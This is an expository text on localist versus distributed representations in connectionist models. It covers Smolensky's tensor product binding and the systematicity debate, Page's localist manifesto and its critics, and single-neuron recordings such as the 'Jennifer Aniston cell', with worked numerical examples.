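Either description is enough to predict everything that happens, and in both, each new value is a weighted sum of old values. Someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which columns belonged to the physical units. A second network with one unit for P and one for Q, each connected only to itself, would go through the same states. It would be localist for the patterns that the first network distributes over two units. A simple learning rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends, also has the same form in both descriptions. Smolensky called this kind of match an isomorphism between the levels.

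It holds only for linear networks, in which every unit's activation is a weighted sum. Such networks are limited, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. To do more, the units need a nonlinear step, such as the logistic curve or a threshold. Suppose that any unit whose total is negative takes the value 0. This time the input sets the units to 1 and −1, so the network starts with Q alone.

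| Step | Linear: units | Linear: P and Q | With cutoff: units | With cutoff: P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, −1 | 0, 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.20, −0.20 | 0, 0.28 | 0.20, 0 | 0.14, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.04, −0.04 | 0, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.11, 0.03 |

In the linear network, Q fades and P never appears. With the cutoff, P appears and after two steps is four times as strong as Q. The cutoff is simple to describe in terms of units, because it applies to each one separately, but not in terms of patterns, because its effect on P depends on how much Q is present. To predict the pattern strengths, we have to convert them to activations, apply the cutoff and convert back. Applying the cutoff directly to P and Q would not produce the same behavior, because neither strength is negative at the first step and the cutoff would change nothing.

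This is why the unit description, or neuron basis, is special in a nonlinear network. Apart from trivial changes such as renumbering the units, only this description gives the laws a simple form. The pattern description can still be useful. The run that started from 3 and 1 never produces a negative total, so adding the cutoff wouldn't change any number in the first table, and the laws for P and Q remain exact there. In the second run they fail at the first step. Smolensky made the same point on a larger scale in 1988, when he claimed that conceptual laws hold approximately, and only under some conditions.

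Even in a linear network, damage affects individual units rather than individual patterns. Removing unit 1 from the state (3, 1) reduces the strength of P from 2.83 to 0.71 and changes that of Q from 1.41 to −0.71. No lesion to a single unit could remove P and spare Q.

In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) gives the neurons a distinguished set of axes but still holds that single neurons have no conceptual meaning. In his view, the parts the network computes with are not the parts that carry meaning. One could also argue that the units are the meaningful parts. The nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, so a network may learn more easily if the features it needs to keep apart lie on separate units. The geometry is compatible with both views, which is partly why interpretability researchers were still citing the 1986 chapter in 2026.

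### Coffee with and without the cup

If concepts are patterns, it should be possible to find the pattern for a concept inside the pattern for something more complex. In his best-known example, Smolensky subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee to find the part that stands for coffee.

| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
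|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glass touching wood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved porcelain surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burnt odor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oblong silver object | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting an empty cup from a cup of coffee leaves a description of coffee in a cup: a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, shaped like the inside of the cup and touching porcelain. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would presumably leave dry brown granules touching metal, and a coffee tree would leave beans. Smolensky concludes that the network has a family of similar patterns for coffee rather than a single one, and that talk of "the" representation of coffee is a convenient approximation.

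In a symbolic program, the symbol COFFEE is the same wherever it occurs, and its context consists of the other symbols around it. In Smolensky's network, the context is part of the representation of coffee itself, among its microfeatures. The network's weights can therefore directly produce different responses in different contexts, such as treating coffee as a scalding risk when it is in a cup but not when it is in a can.

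The example is weaker evidence than it seems because Smolensky chose the features by hand. Two of the four features that remain after the subtraction, the liquid touching porcelain and the liquid with curved sides, implicitly describe the cup. A designer who used separate features for "brown", "liquid" and "porcelain" would get a pattern for coffee that varied less from one context to another. "Finger-sized handle" also isn't obviously finer-grained than an everyday concept. The example shows how a concept could depend on its context in a distributed network, but whether concepts in a trained network, or in a person, vary this much is an empirical question.

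### John loves Mary

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two of the main defenders of the symbolic view, published a long attack on connectionism in the same year as Smolensky's article. Their central argument starts from the observation that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. It is easy to explain on the symbolic view, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and anyone who has the parts and can arrange them can have both thoughts.

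A network with one unit for each thought could easily have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Microfeatures don't obviously help. If the network represents a thought by switching on the microfeatures of John, loving and Mary, both thoughts switch on the same units, and the pattern doesn't show who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists could either do without representations that have parts and leave systematicity unexplained, or build such representations and end up implementing a symbolic system.

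Smolensky replied that the objection worked best against networks with one unit per thought, and that distributed patterns do have parts, as the coffee example was supposed to show. But those parts change with context. If the pattern for John differs according to whether John is the lover or the beloved, a network that can form the first pattern may not be able to form the second. Smolensky needed parts that stay the same in every position, and a way to record which position each part occupies.

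Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, supplies both. The paper began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It describes any structure as a set of roles, such as the one who loves and the one who is loved, and a filler for each role. Each filler has a pattern and so does each role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler's pattern by every entry of the role's pattern, and gives each product its own unit. The result is the tensor product of the two patterns, written f ⊗ r. A filler pattern with n entries and a role pattern with m entries need n × m units. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

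s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

If we leave out the verb for now, we can represent John as (1, 2), Mary as (3, 1), the lover role as (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role as (0.8, −0.6). The role patterns are at right angles and each has length 1. "John loves Mary" then takes four units, arranged here in two rows.

| | John as lover | Mary as beloved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.4, −1.8 | 3, −1 |
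| Row 2 | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | 2, 1 |

The network identifies the lover by taking the dot product of each row with the lover pattern. Row 1 gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and row 2 gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is the pattern for John. Using the beloved pattern instead gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. "Mary loves John" has the same fillers and roles as "John loves Mary", but its sum is 2.6, 1.8 in the first row and 2.2, −0.4 in the second, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts.

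This works because the roles are at right angles. In general, unbinding with role j gives

f_j + Σ_{i≠j} (r_i · r_j) f_i

so every other filler leaks in, in proportion to the overlap between its role and the one in question. Suppose that the beloved role is (1, 0), whose dot product with the lover role is 0.6. Asking for the lover now gives (2.8, 2.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary.

The network can correct this error as long as the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To retrieve a filler, it has to unbind with a pattern that is at right angles to every role except that filler's own. Here that pattern is (0, 1.25), and it returns exactly (1, 2). But two role units allow only two linearly independent roles. If we put the verb back in, its role has to be a weighted sum of the other two, and no choice of unbinding patterns can separate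 all three fillers. Smolensky describes this as graceful saturation, in which the network recovers the parts of a structure perfectly up to its capacity and with gradually increasing error beyond it.

Earlier networks had mostly avoided the problem by giving each role its own group of units. Smolensky's example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a window of seven letters, with a separate pool of units for each position and one unit per letter in each pool. In tensor product terms, each position is a role whose pattern has a single active unit, so the role patterns are at right angles to each other. Smolensky compares the pools to the registers of a conventional computer and thinks they waste the benefits of distributed representation. What a network learns about a letter in the third pool doesn't help it with the same letter in the fourth. If neighboring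 positions had overlapping role patterns, some of that learning would carry over, but the leakage just calculated would also occur. Designers of role patterns therefore face the same trade-off between generalization and interference that Hinton and colleagues described for items.

A filler can itself be a bound structure, so the method can represent a sentence inside another sentence. Each level of nesting multiplies the number of units required by the number of entries in a role pattern, so with role patterns of ten entries, three levels require a thousand times as many units as a single filler.

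Some connectionists thought the exercise was misguided, because a network with the right learning rule would find its own way of representing sentences. Smolensky answered that the learning rules of the time were not powerful enough. He added that even if they were, someone would still have to explain how the resulting network represented sentences, and that observation alone had not been enough to explain even much simpler trained networks.

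### Can parts that are not there do anything?

Tensor products show that a network can represent structure without copying it. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two kinds of compositionality. In ordinary notation, the expression for "A and B" contains the expression for "A" as a physical part, which van Gelder calls concatenative compositionality. A scheme is functionally compositional if there are reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering those parts, whether or not the whole contains them.

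Van Gelder illustrates this with a code from mathematical logic that turns formulas into numbers. If the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, the code gives "not P" the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but neither digit appears in 1944 itself. Van Gelder puts tensor products in this second class, and concludes that connectionists can have compositional representations without adopting the symbolic view. He adds that defenders of that view had a reason to insist on literal parts, since they explain what a system does by what its symbols cause, and a symbol has to be present to cause anything.

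Fodor and Brian McLaughlin turned this into an objection to Smolensky in 1990. When a symbolic machine has the thought that John loves Mary, the symbol for John is physically there and can affect what happens next. In the network, only the four activations 3, −1, 2 and 1 are physically there. The first is the sum of 0.6 from John and 2.4 from Mary, but the units that receive it get only the 3. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that since John's pattern appears nowhere in the network, it can't cause the network's behavior. They also said that Smolensky had answered the wrong question. He had shown that a network can be systematic, but they wanted to know why minds always are, and nothing about connectionism requires a network to use tensor products.

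Smolensky accepted that the constituents don't do the causal work and denied that they have to. The activations and weights cause the behavior, and the constituents explain why so many different cases come out right. The four units above can illustrate this. Let a layer of connections replace each row (x, y) as follows:

new x = 0.96x + 0.28y
new y = 0.28x − 0.96y

The first row, (3, −1), becomes (2.6, 1.8), and the second, (2, 1), becomes (2.2, −0.4). These are exactly the activations for "Mary loves John". The network has exchanged the lover and the beloved in one step, without extracting John or Mary. The same weights make the exchange for any two fillers, including ones the network has not been given before, because they turn the lover pattern into the beloved pattern and vice versa, and leave the fillers unchanged. If we looked only at the activations, these results would seem like a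 long list of coincidences.

Smolensky later proved that a single linear transformation can compute each of a whole class of operations on symbolic structures, including operations that build structures, take them apart and rearrange them. He describes the result as symbolic functions without symbolic computation, because no step-by-step procedure over symbols corresponds to what happens inside the network. Linear transformations can also produce patterns that don't correspond to any symbolic structure, such as one halfway between the patterns for John and Mary, so he adds a nonlinear process that pulls the network's state toward patterns that do.

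On the narrower issue, Smolensky has the stronger argument, because John and Mary can be exchanged systematically without relying on literal parts. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that a network could lack this ability, but so could a symbolic program, since a programmer can write a grammar that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Neither architecture guarantees systematicity by itself, so each side has to add an assumption about which of the possible machines the mind is.

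A harder problem for Smolensky is that a sum can be divided in many ways. The activations 3, −1, 2 and 1 are also the sum of a filler (3, 2) in the role (1, 0) and a filler (−1, 1) in the role (0, 1). The four numbers alone give no reason to prefer the division into John and Mary. The reason lies in the rest of the network, whose weights exchange the lover and beloved patterns but not (1, 0) and (0, 1). So anyone who claims to have found a constituent in an activation pattern also has to show that the weights downstream respond to it.

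## The case for localist models

Smolensky had to show how a network could respond to John when John's pattern was only part of a sum. A localist network avoids this problem because one unit stands for John and other units can connect to it. Localists valued this directness, but they didn't have to believe that the brain uses one cell per concept. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, argued against both that idea and its opposite in a single report.

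### Between one cell and all of them

In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) concludes that the brain's wiring encodes concepts directly. People perform many simple tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, only about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch, which leaves no time for a general-purpose program to fetch stored symbols and interpret them one after another. Feldman considers two extreme forms of direct encoding. On the "punctate" view, each concept has exactly one neuron. On the "holographic" view, every neuron in a system takes part in every concept, much as each piece of a hologram stores the whole image.

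Many people rejected the punctate view because neurons die. Feldman thought this objection was weak. He assumed that 100,000 of the brain's 100 billion neurons die each day, which comes to about 2.6% over 70 years. A concept represented by one neuron would have about a one in 40 chance of being lost. If five neurons each represented the concept, the chance of losing all five would be about one in 90 million.

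Feldman's more serious objection is that the brain doesn't have enough neurons to give each combination of visual properties its own. The visual system is sensitive to at least six properties at each point of an image: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. Ten values for each property give a million combinations per point. There are about a million points, so one neuron for each combination at each point would take a trillion neurons, ten times as many as the brain has.

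His solution, which is related to coarse coding, uses units that are each finely tuned to one property and coarsely tuned to the other five. Suppose each unit responds to one of ten values of its main property and one of two ranges of each other property. Covering every combination then takes 10 × 2^5 = 320 units for each property, or 1,920 units per point instead of a million. One unit in each of the six sets is active, and together these six units identify one combination. However, two objects at the same point can produce false combinations of their properties.

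This confusion is much worse on the holographic view, because the patterns for any two concepts blend when both are active. Feldman cites David Willshaw's calculation that, to avoid this, the number of active units should grow only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of a million units should use about 20 for each concept. Widely spread patterns also need too much wiring. If 1,000 units stand for "salty" and have to reach 200 other concepts, they need 200,000 connections. Routing them through one intermediate unit takes 1,200. Feldman also knew of no holographic scheme that could represent the structure of a concept, such as the fact that a grandmother's left leg is slightly shorter than her right.

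Feldman proposed that each concept uses between 3 and 100 units, and that these groups overlap. He also addressed how a brain that grows almost no new connections could represent a new concept. Hinton and colleagues had pointed out that a single unit with the right connections almost certainly doesn't exist. Feldman agreed and counted this against the punctate view, but he had calculated that a randomly connected network of realistic size is quite likely to contain a suitable cluster of about 20 units.

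These arguments put Feldman closer to Hinton and colleagues than the labels "local" and "distributed" suggest. Hinton and colleagues' codes weren't holographic, since coarse coding works only if few features are active at once. And because Feldman's groups share units, they count as distributed by the 1986 definition. Feldman also credits years of discussion with Hinton in his acknowledgments. He saw their remaining disagreement as largely about research strategy. He preferred to treat each small group as a single unit, because the modeler then has to spell out how a horse is related to its head, its legs and other animals.

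He conceded that such networks can miss useful generalizations. If a network links hair to mammals only through its units for horses, dogs and other familiar animals, it has no direct way to conclude that an unfamiliar hairy animal is a mammal. It would also need a direct link from hair to mammals.

### How a localist network reads a word

McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model was one of the first successful applications of connectionism to psychology. It has layers of units for the shapes that make up letters, for letters, and for words. Compatible units, such as those for an initial F and the word "fast", excite each other, while incompatible units, such as those for two different words, inhibit each other.

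Suppose a reader sees the word FAST, but the second letter is smudged and could be an A or an H. The units for F, S and T in their positions have an activation of 1, and those for A and H in second position have 0.5 each. In this simplified version, the network has only three word units, which all start at zero. At each step, a word unit gains a tenth of the total activation of its letters and loses half the total activation of the other word units. Activations can't go below 0 or above 1.

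| Step | FAST | FIST | LAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three units respond at first, because each word shares letters with the display. FAST matches best, so its unit inhibits the other two a little more than they inhibit it, and its lead grows until it is the only one active. This competition selects a word without any part of the network comparing the candidates.

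The table leaves out the activation that the full model sends from the word units back to the letter units. At the first step, FAST and LAST both support A, and no word supports H, so the letter layer settles on A. This feedback explains the word superiority effect, the finding that people recognize a letter more reliably in a word than on its own. They also do better when the letter is in a pronounceable non-word, such as NAST. The network has no unit for NAST, but FAST and LAST become partly active and support the A.

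James Anderson and Hinton had described this as a distributed representation of the non-word over the word units. Feldman thought that description was literally false. The word units help identify the A, but they don't represent how NAST sounds or how long it is, and the model wouldn't recognize NAST if it appeared again. For this one task, the network merely behaves as if it represented the non-word.

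### Page's definition

By the late 1990s, fully distributed models dominated connectionist psychology. Modelers usually trained them with backpropagation, which traces output errors back through the network and adjusts each weight to reduce them. This training seldom produces hidden units that stand for single words or people. The British psychologist Mike Page responded in *Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto* (2000), arguing that researchers had underestimated localist models, partly because they misunderstood what localists claimed.

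In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) restates the definition with slight changes. A model is localist for a type of entity, such as words, if every familiar (learned) example has at least one node that "responds maximally" to it, and if the learning or representation of that type of entity is a focus of theoretical interest. A node can be a cell, an assembly of cells or a small column of cortex, and an example can have several nodes.

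Other units can therefore be active too, and a localist model can contain distributed patterns at other levels, as the interactive activation model does in its letter layer. Page opposed "thoroughgoing" distributed representation, which in a theory about words would mean that no unit stands for a word. On this definition a model is either localist or not, and Page considers the term "semi-localist" meaningless.

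Activity can be widely spread even in the localist layer. Page demonstrated this with a network that had one unit for each of 110 photographs of faces, each reduced to 50 numbers. Each unit's input was a fixed amount minus the distance between the current photograph and the one stored in its weights, so similar faces also excited it. The units inhibited each other, and the first to reach an activation of 1 identified the photograph. The network identified all 110 correctly in each of ten trials. It scored 0.85 on an index of how widely activity is spread. Neuroscientists had taken values above about 0.60 on this index to indicate a "very distributed code". Page also used the network to dispute a well-known interpretation of recordings from monkeys' brain cells.

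Some of the commentaries published with the manifesto attacked its definition of "localist". *Some counter-examples to Page's notion of "localist"* (2000) objected that the definition's terms were too vague to draw a principled distinction. Golden (2000), in *Some cautionary remarks on the "localist model" concept*, argued that "familiar example" has meaning only relative to a task. For instance, if a network sorts words into nouns and verbs, its familiar examples could be the words or the two classes.

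Taken literally, the definition is very broad. If 100 units respond to ten words with random strengths, each unit will respond most strongly to one of the words, and the chance that every word has at least one such unit is about 99.97%. The network would then count as localist, even though nothing in it was set up to represent words.

Page later added that an item's unit must be more active than the others when the item appears, and that this lead must be detectable and functionally important. The random network would meet the condition about activity for roughly nine words in ten, since some unit is always the most active, though usually by very little. So it is mainly the requirement of functional importance that distinguishes a localist model from the random network. In the reading model, the lead of the unit for FAST matters because it suppresses the other words and strengthens the letter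 A.

Even with this addition, the definition covers many networks that people call distributed. A network with one output unit for each word contains localist representations of words, however its hidden layers work. The disagreement is then about whether a particular stage of processing, such as the one between a word's sound and its meaning, has such units.

### Learning without overwriting

Page argued that localist models avoid the catastrophic forgetting seen in McCloskey and Cohen's network, which lost the sums it had learned earlier. In a typical localist scheme, called competitive learning, a new pattern reaches all the existing units at once. If one of them matches the pattern well enough, it wins the competition and its weights move slightly toward the pattern. Otherwise, an unused unit takes the pattern as its weights. Either way, the other units' weights stay the same.

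The example of apes and onions shows the difference. Suppose a network has a unit for chimpanzees that stores "likes onions" as 1 and a unit for gibbons that stores it as 0. For a familiar animal, the network outputs the value stored by the most active unit. For an unfamiliar one, it averages the values of all partly active units, weighted by their activations. A gorilla activates the chimpanzee unit to 0.6 and the gibbon unit to 0.3, so the estimate is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the network then learns that gorillas dislike onions, it adds a gorilla unit that stores 0, and its answer for chimpanzees stays at exactly 1. In the earlier network with a shared ape unit, learning about gibbons reduced the answer for chimpanzees to 0.75.

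The localist network in this example stores each fact separately and generalizes when it has to answer a question about something new, whereas Hinton and colleagues' networks generalize when they store a fact. Page also describes a slower kind of generalization, in which a network pools many photographs of happy faces and learns which of the 50 numbers indicate happiness. It can then recognize happiness in a face it has not seen before.

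The most substantial reply was Plaut and McClelland's *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations* (2000). It pointed out that this generalization depends on the patterns that the localist units receive. The gorilla excites the chimpanzee unit only because the two animals already have similar input patterns, and Page had not explained how a network could discover such patterns. A network trained with backpropagation can discover them. In 1986, Hinton trained one on the relationships in two family trees, with inputs that contained no information about which people were alike. In some runs, hidden units came to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family.

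A localist can let the lower layers learn distributed patterns and put localist units on top. Carpenter (1999) suggested a model like this. She noted that the usual competitive learning rule doesn't work when several units are active together, because their weights all converge on the same pattern unless learning is very slow, and she proposed a different rule that avoids this. But as Plaut and McClelland said, if the lower layers learn which things are alike, much of the generalization is due to them.

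Plaut and McClelland also asked how a localist network determines when to add a unit. If every encounter with a word or object gets its own unit, the number of units becomes implausibly large. If similar encounters share one, the modeler has to set a threshold for how similar they must be. That threshold determines, for example, whether the misspelling "Antartica" gets a new unit. In their experience, the threshold needs very careful tuning, often to suit the particular training set.

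It is also doubtful that localist units themselves protect against overwriting. Phaf and Wolters (2000), in *A competitive manifesto*, thought that Page had confused the difference between localist and distributed representation with the difference between competitive and associative learning. French's experiments support their view, because the training that best protected old items strengthened two hidden units at a time, which doesn't produce a localist code.

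Plaut and McClelland expected backpropagation to find such patterns on its own where useful. They wrote that it tends to produce dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English aloud, and sparser ones when inputs and outputs are paired arbitrarily, as with faces and names. They admitted that nobody had documented this particularly well. Page considered the sparser patterns equivalent to localist ones. Plaut and McClelland disagreed, because sparse patterns can represent far more items with the same number of units and the same learning procedure can produce denser patterns when those work better.

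### Is it good to be able to adjust the units?

A modeler can change how a localist network treats one word by adjusting only that word's unit. If the FIST unit in the example starts at 0.2 instead of zero, it wins, and the network misreads the smudged FAST as FIST. A modeler could give common words such a head start to make them easier to recognize. Page noted that distributed representations can be hard to manipulate in this way.

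Distributed networks are also usually hard to interpret. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000) considered this more important than any of the computational advantages Page had listed, and concluded that distributed networks therefore contribute little to psychology. That goes too far, since the past-tense and reading models made predictions about behavior that psychologists could test without knowing what each hidden unit meant. But it is much easier to explain a particular mistake in a localist model. For example, FIST won because it had a head start, and changing that one number corrects the mistake.

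Plaut and McClelland agreed that distributed representations are hard to manipulate but considered this a strength. In their models, the learning procedure and the task determine the representations, so a model's failure to match human behavior shows that something is wrong with its principles. They thought localist models gave the modeler too much freedom. For example, Page had added three assumptions to a localist model to reproduce the finding that people more easily process words they learned early in life, but a model without those assumptions could just as well have produced no effect. Plaut and McClelland argued that a good theory should also explain why other results don't occur.

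The head start for FIST has this weakness if the modeler picks its size after seeing which mistakes people make. If the modeler sets the size beforehand from how often each word occurs in print, the model makes a prediction that the data can refute. So the complaint applies more to how people use localist models than to the models themselves.

Another commentary, *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000), supported localism but criticized Page's version as too restrictive because it did not address events, actions and plans. Localist models, like distributed ones, also need a way to represent relations, such as who loves whom.

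In his reply, *Sticking to the manifesto* (2000), Page observed that none of the commentators had questioned whether localist modeling was viable. He maintained that localist models resist interference, have biologically plausible learning rules and explain more than distributed ones. Plaut and McClelland had granted that localist models had made important contributions, but they objected that Page assumed the representations that a theory ought to explain.

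### The argument from two memory systems

Plaut and McClelland also argued that localism does not explain why the brain divides learning between the cortex and the hippocampus. They relied on the theory that the cortex learns slowly and therefore needs a fast-learning hippocampus. If the cortex used localist units, it could learn quickly without damaging existing knowledge, and the hippocampus would seem redundant.

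Page answered in 2017 that slow learning has other uses. A network that learns what happy faces have in common has to average over many examples, so it learns slowly even though its units are localist. Slow learning in the cortex is therefore not evidence for distributed representation.

Page also questioned whether the cortex can learn new facts without losing old ones by practicing both together, as the theory proposes. Suppose that the cortex already knows the names of 1,000 people and the hippocampus has just learned five more. For a new face, the hippocampus supplies the correct name, and the difference between that name and the cortex's answer drives the learning. For an old face, only the cortex has a record of the name. If its answer has begun to drift, the brain has no original answer to compare it with, so the error appears to be zero and practice doesn't correct the drift.

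French had proposed a way around this in 1997. Before any new learning, the brain would feed random inputs to the cortex, record the outputs and store these pairs in the hippocampus. The cortex would then practice the stored pairs along with the new facts. Page replied that even in small simulations, the method had not protected old memories convincingly. He added that it can't work for names, because knowing the name for one face doesn't help predict the name for another, so random inputs won't capture the 1,000 face-name pairs that matter.

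This is a strong objection if the brain has to do all the practicing from memory. But people also meet old friends again and hear their names, which gives the cortex a correct answer from outside. These meetings wouldn't protect the name of someone a person hasn't seen or thought about for 20 years.

Page also cites evidence that the cortex can learn quickly. Merhav, Karni and Gilboa studied a few patients with amnesia from damage to the region that includes the hippocampus. The patients learned made-up names for unfamiliar pictures in as few as three trials and still knew them the next day. But if a picture received a second name five minutes after the first, they remembered neither. Page acknowledges that one would expect interference this severe from fast learning in a distributed cortex. He argues, however, that in such a network the second name should mostly have replaced the first,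 whereas these patients lost both.

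## Grandmother cells and what counts as evidence for them

Page's definition was meant for models of the mind. In 2009, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued in "On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells" that the brain itself may use localist representations. Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010, and Bowers answered them the same year. Both sides relied on recordings from single brain cells, but they disagreed mainly about what a cell has to do to count as representing a person, an object or a word.

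### Bowers's argument

Bowers thought the recordings fit localist models better than distributed ones, although supporters of distributed networks had often claimed that their models resemble the brain more closely. In a localist model, the unit for a word responds most strongly to that word and more weakly to similar ones. If the brain works like this, physiologists should find cells that respond strongly to one familiar thing and hardly at all to most others, and they do. Bowers considered such cells awkward for distributed models because he took those models to use dense codes for recognizing words and objects, with each unit responding to many unrelated things.

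Bowers also complained that critics kept refuting a theory nobody held. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* explains that the theory covers only familiar things. A cell for one person may respond weakly to similar people, and recognition occurs when the cell's activity passes a threshold. Bowers's main example of the confusion is a 2017 experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who showed monkeys unfamiliar human faces. Each cell they recorded tracked one dimension of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and about 200 cells together identified a face. Chang and Tsao concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Tsao added in an interview that no brain has enough cells for the world's six billion people. Bowers replied that a person needs cells only for the people they know, and that no theory gives a monkey a cell for a human stranger.

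He is right about the experiment, because a localist brain would also need some way to describe a new face, and Chang and Tsao may have found it. But his own argument from selective cells is incomplete, because each cell in a sparse distributed code is also silent for nearly everything. Selective cells therefore count against dense codes, but they don't favor localist codes over sparse ones. To choose between those two, we need to know how many things a selective cell responds to.

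### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Researchers can use the same electrodes to record from cells while the patients look at pictures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) did this with eight patients, recording from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

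In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. If a picture excited a cell, the researchers prepared three to eight different pictures of the same thing and showed each one six times, for one second at a time, in a later session. They counted a response only if the cell fired at least twice and its firing exceeded its resting average by more than five standard deviations.

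| Result | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing | 51 |
| Did so for two different things | 8 of the 51 |
| Responded to a person or object and to its written name | 8 of the 132 |

Of the 993, only 343 were certainly single cells. The rest were small clusters of cells whose signals the electrode couldn't separate. Here "cell" means either, unless the difference matters.

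The best-known cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the 80 other pictures the patient saw, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. Another patient had a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A third cell responded to the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. That patient mistook the temple for the opera house, so the cell's activity matched what the patient believed.

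Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that these were grandmother cells. Some cells responded to more than one person or object, and the researchers had tested only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. They were also suspicious of how quickly they had found pictures that made the cells respond. If each cell responded to only one thing, a set of a hundred pictures would be very unlikely to include it.

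### What a hundred pictures can show

Suppose a patient can recognize 10,000 things and one of the patient's cells responds to 50 of them. If an experimenter shows the patient 100 randomly chosen pictures, each has a 0.5% chance of showing one of the 50. The chance that none of them does is 0.995^100, or 61%, and the chance that exactly one does is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995^99, or 30%. So 39% of such cells respond to at least one picture, and about three quarters of those respond to only one. Each of these cells would appear to respond to a single thing, although it responds to 49 others.

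| Things the cell responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance of responding to any of 100 pictures | Share of responding cells that respond to only one picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 77% |
| 150 | 78% | 43% |

Showing more pictures would improve the odds only slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding one other thing among the 10,000, the experimenters would have to show 95% of them. At six seconds each, this would take almost 16 hours, but a recording session lasted about 30 minutes.

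The middle column supports the suspicion about luck. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (Magyar, 2015) reprints the counts from a larger set of recordings, in which patients saw 97 pictures on average. Of the 1,194 hippocampal cells recorded, 175 (15%) responded to at least one picture, whereas we would expect about 1% if each cell responded to only one thing out of 10,000. A defender of grandmother cells could answer that the experimenters chose famous and familiar things, which might have more cells than others. But then fewer than 100 things would have to take up about 15% of the cells in the hippocampus.

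### How many things does a selective cell respond to?

Since nobody can test one cell on everything, researchers estimate response rates from many cells at once. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analyzed 1,425 cells from 11 patients. For each possible response rate, they calculated how likely it was to produce the responses seen in each session. They concluded that a cell most likely responds to between 0.2% and 1% of the things a person knows, with an average estimate of 0.54%. At that average, in an adult who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and about five million cells would respond to each object.

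Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate is of distinct things. A response rate of 0.2% could mean one thing per cell only if the person knew no more than 500 things. Waydo and colleagues did mention one way the number could be that low. The cells might signal that something is recent or familiar, and the memory system might be tracking only a few hundred things at the time. A cell could then respond to only one or a few of them, but it would be a temporary marker, not a permanent cell for Jennifer Aniston.

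The estimate assumes that all cells have the same response rate, but the data fit this assumption poorly. At a rate of 0.54%, about 16 cells should have responded in a typical session, but on average only eight did. Those eight responded to almost as many pictures as the model predicted for all 16. The hippocampal counts that Magyar reprints show the same problem. The last column below is calculated from the average response rate in those data, about 0.26%.

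| Pictures that excited the cell | Cells observed | Cells expected if all had the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 925 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 |

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, fit the same counts much better with two groups of cells. In their model, 7% of the cells in the hippocampus respond to 2.6% of objects, and the other 93% respond to only 0.1%. Most of the cells that responded to a single picture would belong to the second group. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell in that group responds to 10 to 30 of them. When Magyar and Collins allowed for clusters of two cells, the rate for the second group fell to 0.06%, or 6 to 18 objects.

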